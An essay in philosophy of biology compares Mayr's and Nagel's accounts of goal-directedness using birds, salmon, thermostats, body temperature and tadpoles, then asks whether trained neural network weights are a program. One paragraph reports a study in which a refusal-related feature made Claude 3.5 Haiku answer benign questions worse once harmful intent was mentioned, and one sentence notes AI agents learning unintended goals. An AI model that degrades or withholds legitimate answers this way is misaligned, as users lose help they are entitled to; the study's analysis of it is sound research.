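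Their theory does offer a measure of degree other than the range of disturbances. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, argues that goal-directed behavior arises when a thing is partly directed by a field and partly free to wander. A bacterium fits this description well. It swims in short straight runs, then tumbles in a random new direction, and the food gradient only lengthens the runs that happen to head toward food. Gravity and the bowl determine almost everything a marble does, so it has much less freedom and would presumably score low, as would the boulder in its valley.

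The same measure implies, oddly, that an engineer who made a torpedo more accurate would make it less goal-directed. Babcock and McShea say that a torpedo heading straight for its target is not free, and they consider freedom essential to any goal-directed system. Nagel's criteria avoid this result because persistence is an ability to recover from disturbances, and a torpedo can have that ability even when nothing disturbs it.

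## Deciding which goal a system has

Testing a torpedo for persistence requires a candidate goal, such as hitting the ship. The torpedo passes, but it would also pass if the candidate goal were reaching the source of the noise. As long as the ship makes the noise, both descriptions fit every trial. Passing Nagel's tests therefore shows at most that a system has some goal. Okasha thinks the basic problem with Nagel's approach is that behavior underdetermines the goal, since the same behavior is compatible with several goals.

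An engineer could find a negative feedback loop in a machine and still not know the machine's goal. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that one can define negative feedback without mentioning a goal, as the effects of an object's behavior acting back on the object and opposing whatever it is doing.

### Outcomes that occur together

A migrating bird normally reaches warmth, food and a particular region together, so an experimenter has to separate them to find out which is the goal.

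In 1958 the Dutch ornithologist A. C. Perdeck reported on more than 11,000 migrating starlings that researchers had caught in the Netherlands and released in Switzerland. The adults tended to turn toward their usual winter quarters in northern France and southern England. The young birds, on their first migration, mostly kept to the usual southwesterly heading and ended up in southern France and Spain. So the adults' goal seems to have been a region, while the young birds were following a heading that would normally have taken them there.

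The same method suggests that Nagel named the wrong goal for the system that regulates water in the blood. The sensors that control vasopressin release respond mainly to the concentration of dissolved salts, not to the proportion of water. Suppose one person drinks a liter of plain water and another receives a liter of salt water as concentrated as plasma. Both liquids raise the proportion of water in the plasma, because neither contains protein. But the kidneys remove the plain water within a few hours and the salt water much more slowly. The fast response is therefore better described as keeping the concentration of salts steady.

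When one candidate goal includes another, the tester can separate them by offering an outcome that fits only the broader description. For example, a bird heading for a particular warm forest is also heading for somewhere warm. If it passes over equally warm forests with plenty of food and flies on to its own, the narrower description is better.

### Goals that are never reached

Another difficulty is that a salmon whose home stream has dried up can't, strictly speaking, meet Nagel's definition of plasticity, because there are no routes to a stream that doesn't exist. Tugby traces this objection to another paper that Taylor published in 1950. The philosopher Israel Scheffler later developed it. One could reply that a system need not reach its goal, but Braithwaite's theory used past successes as the evidence for what the goal was.

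Tugby discusses Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching itself doesn't show whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or a bird. If having a goal consists in behaving in a certain way, and the behavior fits both goals equally well, then no fact, known or unknown, makes the mouse the goal.

An obvious reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Scheffler answered that it would also have gone to a bowl of cream if one had appeared, although it wasn't crouching there to get cream.

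Sommerhoff's idea of directive correlation suggests a better reply. We should ask what the crouching is adjusted to, not what else would attract the cat. If the mice moved to a hole across the room, the cat would presumably smell them and wait there instead. A bowl of cream would end the crouching. The position of the mice, not that of the cream, thus explains where the cat crouches. This reply works even if the cat never catches anything.

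It also works for the salmon. In the 1970s, the biologist Arthur Hasler and his colleagues exposed young coho salmon to one of two synthetic chemicals and released them into Lake Michigan. When the fish were ready to breed, the researchers added each chemical to a different stream, and most of the salmon they recovered had gone to the stream with the chemical they had been exposed to. A salmon can evidently remember a smell and look for its source. A salmon whose stream has dried up presumably still has that memory, and an experimenter could find out what it was looking for by releasing the smell somewhere else.

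### Systems that go wrong

Bedau's objection that a faulty system would be directed toward the wrong goal seems to apply to animals too. Tugby takes an example from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, in which a bird of prey systematically misses and usually wounds its prey instead of killing it. Since the bird does this reliably, a theory based on behavior might imply that wounding is its goal.

However, persistence requires more than a regular result. A governor with the wrong linkage corrects departures from the wrong speed in both directions, so it is directed toward that speed. The bird does nothing similar to keep its prey alive. If a strike happens to kill, the bird presumably eats the prey and does not strike more gently next time. The bird is therefore directed toward the right outcome but fails to achieve it.

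Another clue is what makes the activity stop. Mayr thought that a goal-directed process ends when it reaches its goal. If the bird goes on attacking a wounded animal but stops once the animal is dead, wounding was not the goal. This clue doesn't help with systems that maintain a state, because they have no final step.

Calling the governor's speed wrong still assumes a standard. The governor's function can supply one, even though its goal has changed. Bedau would look for the standard in what is good for someone, but a tester can find the governor's goal without deciding where that standard comes from. The same distinction between goal and function applies to AI agents that learn a goal their developers did not intend.

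Parasites can produce a similar mismatch in animals. Okasha describes an ant infected with a liver fluke, a parasitic worm that must get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a grazing sheep may swallow it. If the ant climbed back up after being knocked off, Nagel's tests would suggest that the goal of the climb was to reach the tip. But the climb benefits the fluke, while foraging still helps the ant survive. In Okasha's view, a biologist who assumed that everything the ant did served a single goal would misunderstand its behavior. It may therefore be possible to identify a goal for each of the ant's activities but not for the ant as a whole.

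### What the plankton follow

In Wright's plankton example, light, oxygen and danger from predators all change over a day in a lake. An experimenter can use lamps to change the light while keeping the oxygen steady. If the plankton then move with the light, a change in oxygen cannot be controlling them. Wright allowed that a behavior's function could accompany its goal or result from it.

Okasha agrees that a behavior's function can be something that accompanies its goal, but doubts that the two differ when one results from the other. If a behavior leads to a goal, and the goal leads to some benefit, then reaching the goal also helps the animal to survive, so it can equally be called the behavior's function. Which of these effects we call "the" function is partly a matter of convention, and Okasha thinks the same is probably true of "the" goal.

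This argument causes trouble for Okasha's own suggestion that the plankton benefit by escaping predators, a benefit that is supposed merely to accompany a certain level of light. Fish that hunt by sight find it harder to see plankton in dim water, so staying in dim light would itself keep the plankton safe. By Okasha's reasoning, staying in dim light could then be both the goal and the function. Oxygen would have been a clearer example of a benefit that merely accompanies the goal, if Wright had been right about the biology.

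The lamps also don't show whether light is the goal or only a marker for it. *Mistakes in action* (2025) argues that what starts and stops a goal-directed action is a marker for the goal, not the goal itself. Hasler's salmon followed a smell that would normally have marked their home stream to a stream they had never lived in. Similarly, light might be only a marker that the plankton use to avoid predators.

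One way to investigate which goal an animal has is to see whether it responds to more than one sign of the same danger. Some water fleas stay deeper during the day in water that used to hold fish. Responding to both light and the smell of fish is some evidence that their goal is to avoid fish, but it isn't conclusive, because the smell might just lower the level of light they seek.

### The rat and the lever

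Experimenters can also change how much an animal wants an outcome without changing its surroundings. When a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers food, it might be pressing to get the food or just out of habit. Psychologists distinguish these possibilities with a test called outcome devaluation.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a version of this test in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. The experimenters then made some rats dislike the earned pellets, and others the free ones, by giving them an injection that made them ill after they ate that kind. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that disliked the earned pellets pressed less than those that disliked the free ones.

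The final test had to withhold the food because, if the lever had still delivered pellets, even a rat acting from habit might have learned to stop after a few unpleasant mouthfuls. With no pellets to learn from, the rats must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they had later learned about the food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference.

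More practice can remove this effect. In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats that had made 500 did not. For the second group, pressing had apparently become a habit that no longer depended on whether the rat wanted the food.

Psychologists would say that the rats with 500 presses were no longer acting in a goal-directed way, but they use the term more strictly than Mayr or Nagel. Okasha explains that, in this stricter sense, the animal must act because it represents the outcome to itself, which roughly matches Mayr's category of purposive behavior. An insect flying toward a light usually doesn't qualify, although Mayr and Nagel would both call its flight goal-directed. A rat with a habit might still reach the lever from any corner of the cage and walk around an obstacle on the way. By Nagel's criteria, its behavior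 could be directed toward pressing the lever even though it was no longer directed toward getting the food.

Dickinson also required a goal-directed animal to be sensitive to what its action causes. If the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn the change. Okasha thinks this requirement is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a desire without being able to work out which action causes which result. Okasha prefers to ask whether the behavior is so flexible and complex that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires. Okasha admits that this test is vaguer, and it gives an experimenter much less to measure.

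### What Mayr and Nagel can appeal to

On Mayr's account, a system's goal is the one its program specifies. In principle, this gives a clear answer even if the outcome never occurs or an injury prevents an animal from carrying out its program, because neither changes what the program specifies. The young starlings presumably inherited something like an instruction to fly southwest for a certain distance, but we infer this from where they went after researchers moved them to Switzerland. As long as biologists have to infer programs from behavior, Mayr needs the same experiments as Nagel to decide between rival goals.

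Nagel can appeal to hypothetical as well as actual behavior. Tugby points out that Nagel described the blood-water system partly in terms of what the kidneys and muscles would have done if the blood had contained more or less water. But such statements can give the wrong answer about a system's goal. In another of Scheffler's examples, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door. It seems to want to get out, and we might take this to mean that it would leave if the door opened. But suppose it is freezing outside, and the dog would feel the cold and decide to stay. Getting out was still its goal while it pawed at the door.

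If we add that the dog would leave provided its goal did not change, the definition of a goal itself mentions goals. If we specify ideal conditions instead, we have to know the goal to know which conditions are ideal for reaching it. Saying the dog would leave unless something prevented it would be trivial.

Tugby compares this with a problem about physical properties. Normally, a live wire would pass current if a conductor touched it, but someone could fit a device that cut the power at the moment of contact. The wire would then fail the test even though it had been live until that moment. Tugby concludes that hypothetical behavior may be a symptom of having a goal rather than what it is to have one. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness might be a real power of the system, which explains why statements about how the system would behave are true.

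This is a serious objection to defining goals by hypothetical behavior, but a weaker one to using such behavior as evidence. An electrician can test a wire by touching it with a conductor and look for an unusual device if the result is surprising. Similarly, an experimenter could open the cave door on a mild day.

Nagel also has a possible answer to what makes the hypothetical statements true, because he held that goal-directedness depends on how a system's parts are organized. Perhaps the organization of the dog's brain determines what the dog would do in each situation, and a scientist could describe that organization without mentioning goals. Tugby doubts that anyone can show this without referring to goals. If Nagel's answer is right, though, he and Mayr both hold that something inside the system determines what its goal is, and both rely on behavior to discover it. Okasha shares both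 views, but would replace Mayr's program with an inner representation of the goal.

### Whether observers project goals

Perhaps there is no fact about which goal a system has. Okasha argues that Mayr and Nagel were too quick to assume that goal-directedness is a real property that their examples share. Biologists seldom use the term, though neuroscientists and psychologists often do. The examples also have little in common. Okasha says that explaining how a salamander regrows a leg tells us nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. Psychologists have also found that, from an early age, people tend to see purposes where there are none.

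Okasha suggests that these processes may be united by our reaction to them. They look to us like the work of someone with a goal in mind, so we project a goal onto them. Okasha does not apply this conclusion to every case, because many human actions do arise from representations of goals, and it would be surprising if no other animals' actions did, given their similar brains and shared ancestry with us. The argument is mainly about the broad class that also includes embryos, kidneys and engines.

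The psychological evidence that people are biased toward seeing purposes, much as they see faces in clouds, doesn't show that no system has a purpose. The bias is a reason to test our judgments, and experiments have corrected some of them. For example, *Portia* spiders seemed to plan their detours until researchers found the simple rule that they follow. Similarly, observers' expectations had no effect on where the starlings released in Switzerland went.

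Bedau objects that if goals depended on human interest, nothing would have had a goal before there were humans. Okasha could reply that a process might have been goal-directed even then, in the sense that it would have struck us as goal-directed if we had been there to see it. A Jurassic leaf could have been green in a similar sense, because it would have looked green to us.

Nahas disagrees with Okasha, arguing that organisms really are purposive because they are agents that pursue a way of life. On this view, a goal must originate in an agent, and artifacts have purposes only because agents make and use them. This would explain why a bird's goals belong to the bird, but it also excludes the inanimate systems that Nagel wanted to include. Calling a tadpole an agent is also unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that its development is goal-directed.

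Okasha's strongest point is that the examples differ so much, yet understanding one can sometimes help explain another. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared overcorrecting machines to patients with cerebellar disease, and the comparison depended on a shared form of control, not just on a similar impression in observers. It supports Nagel's view for systems that correct their errors, including many in animals and machines. It gives his view less support in the case of the snake's strike, which involves no correction.

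## Thermostats and organisms under both analyses

A household thermostat is one of the simplest machines that correct their own errors, and its behavior is easy to calculate. Suppose a room loses 0.1 °C per hour for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, and its heater adds 3 °C per hour while on. Someone has set the dial to 20 °C, so the thermostat switches the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C.

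When it is 0 °C outside, the room loses about 2 °C per hour. With the heater on, it therefore warms by 1 °C per hour and takes an hour to get from 19.5 °C to 20.5 °C. With the heater off, it cools back to 19.5 °C in half an hour. The heater runs for 60 minutes out of every 90, or 67% of the time.

The table compares this room with an identical one whose heater runs 67% of the time regardless of the temperature.

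| Temperature outside | Share of time the thermostat runs the heater | Where the room with the thermostat settles | Where the room with the fixed heater settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 33% | 20 °C | 30 °C |
| 0 °C | 67% | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| −5 °C | 83% | 20 °C | 15 °C |
| −10 °C | 100% | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| −15 °C | 100% | 15 °C | 5 °C |

At −10 °C the heater has to run all the time, and in colder weather it can't keep the room at 20 °C.

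### Nagel's tests

The system here is the room, heater and thermostat, and the candidate goal is a temperature between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, the thermostat brings a room at 10 °C into this range in about six and a half hours by leaving the heater on, and a room at 28 °C in about three hours by leaving it off. Reaching the range from both temperatures is weaker evidence of plasticity than it looks, because the room with the fixed heater also does so, though it takes more than a day. That room reaches the range because a warm room loses heat faster than a cool one. It follows the same law as a cooling iron bar, except that it settles 20 °C above its surroundings.

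A change in the weather distinguishes the two rooms, but opening a window for ten minutes would not do so either, since it only gives each room a new starting temperature. If the temperature outside falls from 0 °C to −5 °C, the thermostat runs the heater for longer and the room stays in the range. The other room cools to 16.8 °C after ten hours and eventually settles at 15 °C. The thermostat's persistence also has an upper limit. On a 25 °C day the room warms to 25 °C because the system cannot cool it.

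The thermostat also passes the orthogonality test. When the room gets too cold, the heater turns on and helps to warm it. An electrician who disconnects the thermostat can run the heater by hand in a hot room or leave it off in a cold one. Heat loss through the walls also helps to bring an overheated room back to 20 °C, but the temperatures inside and outside determine its rate, much as a marble's position in a bowl determines the force on it. Under Nagel's criteria, the system is therefore goal-directed because of the thermostat and heater, not the walls.

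Some heaters regulate themselves without a thermostat. They contain a ceramic whose electrical resistance rises steeply above a certain temperature, so they produce less heat as they get hotter. Such a heater stays at nearly the same temperature in cold or warm air. It would fail the test for orthogonality because nobody can disconnect the ceramic's resistance from its temperature, yet it behaves much like a heater with a thermostat. Okasha describes Nagel as looking for a purely behavioral definition of goal-directedness. If so, orthogonality does not belong in the definition, because testing for it requires knowing how a device works.

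### Whether a dial setting is a program

On Mayr's account, the obvious candidate for the thermostat's program is the dial setting. It is material, exists before the heater comes on, and controls the outcome, since turning the dial to 18 °C makes the room settle at 18 °C. It seems fair to call the setting prearranged information, because the dial shows what temperature the room will reach.

The dial setting specifies the goal, but it does not contain the instructions that Mayr also required. The genome has the opposite problem, because it contains instructions but no blueprint of the goal. In an old mechanical thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch, and no part encodes the rule that the heater should come on when the room is too cold. A digital thermostat stores both the chosen temperature and the code that compares it with the measured one. On a strict reading of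 Mayr's definition, only the digital thermostat has a program, even if both heat a room in exactly the same way, and that is a good reason to read the definition less strictly.

The answer also depends on which of Mayr's texts one follows, because he counted some machines as goal-directed in 1961 and 1974 but later excluded them. Even the earlier view is not entirely clear, since MacNeill's summary of the 1974 paper includes the claim that programs are at least partly the product of natural selection. A thermostat could meet that condition only indirectly, through the evolved brains of its designers.

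### Whose goal it is

Many people would say that the goal belongs to the owner, who wants a warm room, and that the thermostat is just a tool. Nahas's view that goals must originate in an agent implies the same. Bechtel and Bich (2024) report in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* that the philosopher Hans Jonas made a similar criticism of cybernetics in 1953. Jonas thought that goals come from the larger system in which a feedback mechanism operates, and that the cyberneticists had ignored that system.

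Nagel would probably have replied that whether a system is directed toward a goal is a separate question from where the goal came from. Suppose a cleaner accidentally knocks an office thermostat to 17 °C on a Friday evening. All weekend, the heating keeps the empty office at 17 °C, running longer when the weather gets colder. Nobody wants the office at 17 °C, so this can't be the owner's goal. To predict the office's temperature correctly, someone would need to know the thermostat's setting rather than what the owner wanted.

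This reply fits Nagel's wider aim of showing that goal-directed processes need no special form of explanation. The setting, the heater and the heat loss explain why the office stayed at 17 °C, without reference to anybody's wishes. Nagel could also accept that the owner and the heating form a larger goal-directed system. When the owner arrives on Monday, feels cold and turns up the dial, that system returns the office to a comfortable temperature.

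Part of the objection still holds. A thermostat isn't harmed if the office gets cold, but a mammal's brain helps to control the body's temperature and stops working if that temperature gets too high or too low. Nagel's criteria don't capture this difference, because they concern only whether the system returns to a state.

### Body temperature

Bechtel and Bich (2024) make this difference central to *Situating homeostasis in organisms*. They argue that an organism both carries out its own regulation and is what that regulation maintains, and they trace the idea to two physiologists, Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon. Bernard wrote in the nineteenth century that birds and mammals can live independently of their surroundings because they keep their body fluids in the condition their tissues need. Cannon introduced the word "homeostasis" for this kind of steadiness in the 1920s. He rejected "equilibrium"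 because people associated it with a balance of forces in much simpler physical systems. Nagel later tried to draw nearly the same distinction between the kidneys and a marble in a bowl.

Nagel's criteria fit temperature regulation easily. A cold mammal may first curl up or go into a burrow. Cannon explained that if it is still cold, the blood vessels in its skin narrow and its hair forms a protective layer. Then adrenaline increases its heat production, and finally it shivers. A hot mammal widens the same blood vessels and may then sweat. The variety of these responses is evidence of plasticity, and the use of stronger ones when weaker ones fail is evidence of persistence. Sweating and body temperature also seem independent in the way Nagel required, because frightened people can sweat when they are not hot.

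Mayr's account also covers temperature regulation, which Okasha gives as one of its examples, but fits it less well. Mayr thought that a teleonomic process stops when it reaches its goal, whereas a mammal regulates its temperature for as long as it lives. His account could apply to a single episode, such as a bout of shivering, but it is harder to say whether anything in the animal specifies the temperature at which the shivering should stop.

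### Regulation without a set point

Physiologists influenced by cybernetics assumed that the body has a set point, a target temperature like the one on a thermostat's dial. In 1965 Hammel proposed that the body responds in proportion to the difference between its temperature and this set point. He thought that part of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, worked much like a thermostat. Bernard and Cannon had earlier described ranges rather than exact values. Cannon, for example, said that normal human temperature varies between 36.3 and 37.3 °C over a day.

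Later research showed that the regulated temperature can change. When body temperature is 38 °C, a person with a rising fever shivers and adds blankets to warm toward a higher temperature, while a runner sweats to cool toward the normal one. Their responses reveal different goal states that a temperature reading alone would not show. Bechtel and Bich report that Nicholas Mrosovsky showed in 1971 that a hibernating mammal also regulates its temperature, but at a lower level, whereas Bernard had thought it stopped controlling its temperature.

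Animals also prepare for changes that have not happened yet. Their internal clocks alter their body temperature over the day, even in constant surroundings. Nagel's formal account describes one part changing to make up for a change in another, so it doesn't obviously cover a response that comes before the change. Sommerhoff's idea of directive correlation handles such cases better, because it requires the response to suit the circumstances but not to follow a disturbance.

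The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky argues that several independent control loops each respond to temperature in their own way, and that the body settles at what he calls a balance point. In his view, the hypothalamus does not compare the body's temperature with a reference value, so animals have no set point, not even one that can be adjusted like a dial.

A simplified example shows how this could work. Let *T* be an animal's temperature in degrees Celsius. Suppose one set of nerves adjusts the animal's heat production to 840 − 20*T* watts, and another adjusts the blood flow to its skin so that it loses 30*T* − 1,010 watts. At 37 °C the animal produces and loses 100 watts, so its temperature stays there. If the animal gets warmer, it loses more heat than it produces and cools down. If a cold wind adds 25 watts to its heat loss at every temperature, its temperature settles at 36.5 °C instead,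 where production and loss are both 110 watts. The animal stays close to 37 °C, but that number appears in neither formula, and no part of the animal compares anything with it.

Nagel's account can still count the animal as goal-directed, though its balance point may sound like the resting place of a marble, because the nerves change the condition of other parts and an injury could disconnect them. If Romanovsky is right, Mayr's account fits a thermostat better than a mammal, because only the thermostat has a part that specifies its goal. Mayr could say that an inherited program specifies the mammal's control loops, but then the goal would not be coded in the program. Okasha's proposal faces the same difficulty, since no inner state would represent 37 °C.

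Nagel still has to say what the goal state is, and no single temperature range will do. In the 1950s the physiologist Knut Schmidt-Nielsen and his colleagues found that a camel without water lets its temperature rise from about 34 °C in the morning to about 40 °C in the afternoon. When it has enough water, its temperature varies by only about 2 °C. Sweating would keep the thirsty camel cooler but use up water it can't spare.

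One solution is to define the goal state as whatever temperature the animal defends in its present circumstances. An experimenter can test this by warming and cooling the animal, but has to repeat the test when the animal is thirsty, feverish or hibernating. Another solution, following Bernard, is to define the goal as maintaining the conditions the animal's tissues need. This explains why the camel saves water, but is too general to predict how warm the camel will get. It seems best to use the narrower definition to test for goal-directedness and the broader one to explain why the defended temperature changes.

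### A developing tadpole

A tadpole's development fits Mayr's categories well because it ends in a definite structure, the adult frog. The missing blueprint is still a problem, but an experiment supports Mayr's emphasis on what the organism already contains. In 1912 the biologist J. F. Gudernatsch fed tadpoles horse thyroid, and they turned into tiny frogs much earlier than usual. Although the horse tissue started the change, something in the tadpoles determined that they would become frogs.

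Nagel's criteria can apply to bodily growth as well as behavior. The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* contains rules by the biologist E. S. Russell that cover both. One rule is that the end state is more constant than the method of reaching it, and another is that greater use of other methods may make up for a deficient one.

The result of a test for persistence can depend greatly on the disturbance, as experiments on frog embryos show. In 1888 the embryologist Wilhelm Roux used a hot needle to kill one of the first two cells of a frog embryo. The surviving cell formed only half an embryo, which suggested that it could not compensate for the loss. But Roux had left the dead cell in place. In 1910 J. F. McClendon removed one of the two cells, and the other formed a whole embryo.

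Older tadpoles can correct some errors too. In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin reported on tadpoles whose faces had developed abnormally. As the tadpoles grew, many misplaced parts, including jaws, moved closer to their normal positions. If the parts had followed a fixed sequence of movements, each would have moved as far as it does in a normal tadpole, and the errors would have remained.

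Development is harder for Nagel's formal account, which describes a fixed set of parts that compensate for one another. A tadpole loses its gills and tail and grows lungs and legs, so a part that makes corrections early may not exist later. One could analyze each stage separately, but then the frog would be the goal state of only the last stage, and one would still need to explain what directs the whole sequence toward it. Mayr has an advantage here because the tadpole carries essentially the same DNA throughout.

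### Comparing the verdicts

An ordinary clock set ten minutes slow stays ten minutes slow, so it shows no persistence toward the correct time. A radio-controlled clock does show this persistence, because it adjusts itself to a time signal. The table covers an ordinary striking clock and gives Mayr's earlier and later verdicts where they differ.

| Case | Mayr's account | Nagel's account |
|---|---|---|
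| Cooling iron bar | Not goal-directed. Natural laws and the properties of iron explain where the process ends. | Not goal-directed. It reaches room temperature from any starting temperature, but no part compensates for a change in another. |
| Marble in a bowl | Not goal-directed. Gravity and the shape of the bowl explain where it stops. | Not goal-directed if another part has to compensate. Plasticity and persistence alone would not exclude it. |
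| Striking clock | Goal-directed in 1974, because its mechanism holds prearranged information. Only an analog in 1992. | Not goal-directed. It does not correct itself when it is wrong. |
| Thermostat | Goal-directed in 1974, if a dial setting counts as a program. Only an analog in 1992. | Goal-directed. The heater compensates for the weather within limits, and its connection to the room's temperature depends on the wiring. |
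| Knee-jerk | Probably not goal-directed. Mayr thought it an irrelevant property of certain nerves, although its nerves develop under genetic control. | The kick of a seated patient is not goal-directed, because nothing corrects it. The same reflex may be part of a goal-directed system when it steadies a standing person. |
| Developing tadpole | Goal-directed, if instructions without a blueprint count as a program. | Goal-directed. It can make up for missing or misplaced parts, though its changing body makes orthogonality hard to test. |
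| Migrating bird | Goal-directed. Biologists infer an inherited program, which experience may complete. | Goal-directed. It corrects for crosswinds, and some experienced birds also correct for being moved, though the goal may be a heading or a region. |

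## Whether trained network weights are a program in Mayr's sense

A person sets a thermostat's target temperature by turning its dial. A neural network also runs on stored numbers, called weights, but a large language model has billions of them, and a training procedure finds their values instead of a person choosing each one. Mayr took his examples of programs from organisms and ordinary machines, so whether weights count as a program must be judged from his definitions.

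A network turns its input into a list of numbers. It multiplies these by weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple extra step, such as replacing negative sums with zero. Further layers do much the same with the results. The last layer's numbers are the output, which might be a score for each possible next word or each possible move in a game. Researchers call the numbers computed along the way activations. They change with the input, while the weights normally stay the same after training.

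Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, and works out for each weight whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have reduced that error. It then adjusts every weight a little and goes on to the next example. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a score instead of correct answers to copy, and the adjustments make actions that led to high scores more likely.

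### A controller with two weights

Two weights are enough to control a machine that heats and cools a room. Suppose the machine measures the room's temperature *T* in degrees Celsius and changes it by *b* − *wT* degrees per hour, where *w* and *b* are the weights. Its owner provides two examples: the machine should warm the room by 2 °C per hour at 16 °C and cool it by 2 °C per hour at 24 °C. Training would bring *w* close to 0.5 and *b* close to 10, the only values that fit both examples.

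If the room keeps its heat, the temperature stops changing when *b* − *wT* is zero, which happens at *b*/*w*, or 20 °C. That number appears in neither the examples nor the weights. Only the ratio of the two weights encodes the goal. Doubling both, to *w* = 1 and *b* = 20, would make the controller approach the same temperature twice as fast. Raising *b* from 10 to 12 and leaving *w* alone would make the room settle at 24 °C.

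Even this is harder to read if the room leaks heat. Suppose the room loses 0.1 °C per hour for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, and it is 0 °C outside. The original controller now holds the room at 16.7 °C, while the one with *w* = 1 and *b* = 20 holds it at 18.2 °C. The original controller is still heating at 16.7 °C and would stop only at 20 °C, so it is more plausible that both have the same goal and fall short of it by different amounts. Someone who looked only at the thermometer would conclude that they had different goals.

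An iron bar cooling in a 20 °C room can obey the same equation. If its temperature changes at an hourly rate of half the difference between the room's temperature and its own, that rate is 0.5(20 − *T*), which equals 10 − 0.5*T*. A graph of the bar's temperature would be indistinguishable from a graph of the controlled room's. Since a cooling piece of iron is one of Mayr's standard examples of a process without a program, we can't tell from the equation whether a system has one.

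The difference is where the numbers come from. For the bar, 20 is the temperature of its surroundings, and 0.5 depends on its size, surface and material. Mayr acknowledged that different substances cool at different rates, but held that properties shared by every sample of a substance are nothing like a coded program. That reply covers the bar's material but not its size or surface, so it helps to consider what happens when the bar and the controller are moved to other rooms. In a 15 °C room, the bar settles at 15 °C, and to make it settle at 24 °C, someone would first have to bring the room to 24 °C. The controller takes any well-insulated room to 20 °C because it keeps its two numbers when moved.

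### Three candidates for the program

A network in use involves weights, the code that runs them, and some input. For a language model, the input is a prompt written by a user or developer. The table applies Mayr's five questions to three combinations of these.

| Question | Weights alone | Weights and code | Weights, code and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it something material? | Yes, as physical states of memory chips | Yes | Yes |
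| Did it exist before the process began? | Yes, if training has finished | Yes | Yes, for the response to that prompt |
| Does it hold coded or prearranged information? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the information control the process? | Only when code uses it | Yes | Yes |
| Does it include a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using it? | No | Instructions, but not necessarily a separate blueprint | Often both, if the prompt describes the outcome |

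The weights alone are not a program in Mayr's sense because nothing in them specifies how to use them. A file that contains 10 and 0.5 does not determine a temperature. If a programmer swapped the two numbers by mistake, the rate would be 0.5 − 10*T, and the controller would take the room to 0.05 °C. The code supplies those instructions, but it does little to determine which goal the system has, since the same code takes the room to 24 °C when *b* is 12.

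Suppose a user asks a language model to translate a letter into French without any sentence longer than ten words. The prompt describes the outcome before the model writes anything, and the weights and code determine how the model gets there. Together, the prompt, weights and code match Mayr's blueprint and instructions better than either of the other candidates. On this reading, much of the goal comes from the user, as the torpedo's target came from the naval officer. But an open program also allows outside input. A gosling learns from experience what to follow, and Mayr did not think this made its following any less teleonomic.

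Some tendencies are already in the weights, and a prompt only brings them out. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to a single internal feature connected with refusing requests, and suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%. Because guessing would also score about 50%, the feature seems to block the right answer rather than direct the model to the wrong one. In Mayr's terms, this looks more like a reflex, such as blinking, than goal-directed behavior, such as migration.

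Which combination of weights, code and prompt to test as the program depends on the process. For a particular task, the prompt is part of the program. For a tendency that appears across many prompts, the weights and code are the better candidate, and each prompt is a circumstance in which the tendency may appear.

### The case for counting weights

Trained weights, together with the code that runs them, easily meet most of Mayr's requirements for a program. Coming from training does not disqualify them on the version of his account that ignores origins, and the gosling's open program was also partly learned.

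Mayr's categories also have a place for trained weights. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) compares weights to a network's developing body, and backpropagation, the usual method of working out how to adjust each weight, to a body's adaptation during its life. This is close to Mayr's somatic program, such as the one in the turkey's nervous system that runs its display. The network's design and training procedure would then correspond to the turkey's genes, which guide the building of the program but do not run the display.

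Other writers draw the line between program and non-program differently. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) calls neural networks "learnable programs", with the learner as the programmer and the inner layers as the instructions. *Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence* (2024) matches the parts of a brain-like network to those of a Turing machine, an idealized computer. It pairs the gene with the machine's program and the synaptic weights with things the program works on, such as the machine's memory, so the weights count as data.

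Mayr would not have had to choose between these schemes, because he recognized both genetic and somatic programs. His definition also requires only that information control the process, which data can do. The notched wheel in a striking clock could be classed as program or data, and it controls the number of strikes in either case.

### The case against

One objection is that weights contain no separate blueprint. Anyone can calculate the 20 °C target from the controller's weights, but no part of the controller stands for it, and *w* also affects how fast the room gets there. A digital thermostat stores its target as a separate number. An engineer could rewrite the controller's formula as *w*(*g* − *T*), with *g* stored as 20, and the room would behave exactly as before. If a blueprint has to be a separate part, only the rewritten controller has a program.

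Mayr could accept this result, since his account is about what a system contains and not just how it behaves. But accepting it would create a serious problem for him, because the genome has no separate blueprint either, so the same standard would exclude the tadpole along with the trained controller.

A second objection is that nobody wrote the weights. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes language models as "grown, not built", and adds that nobody really knows how training produces a working AI. But nobody wrote the genome either, and Mayr thought natural selection had produced every genetic program. A network's weights can also be partly trained and partly written. *WeightCode* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes a procedure that measures a trained network, selects some of its units and edits its weights. It would be strange to say that only the edited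 weights were part of a program.

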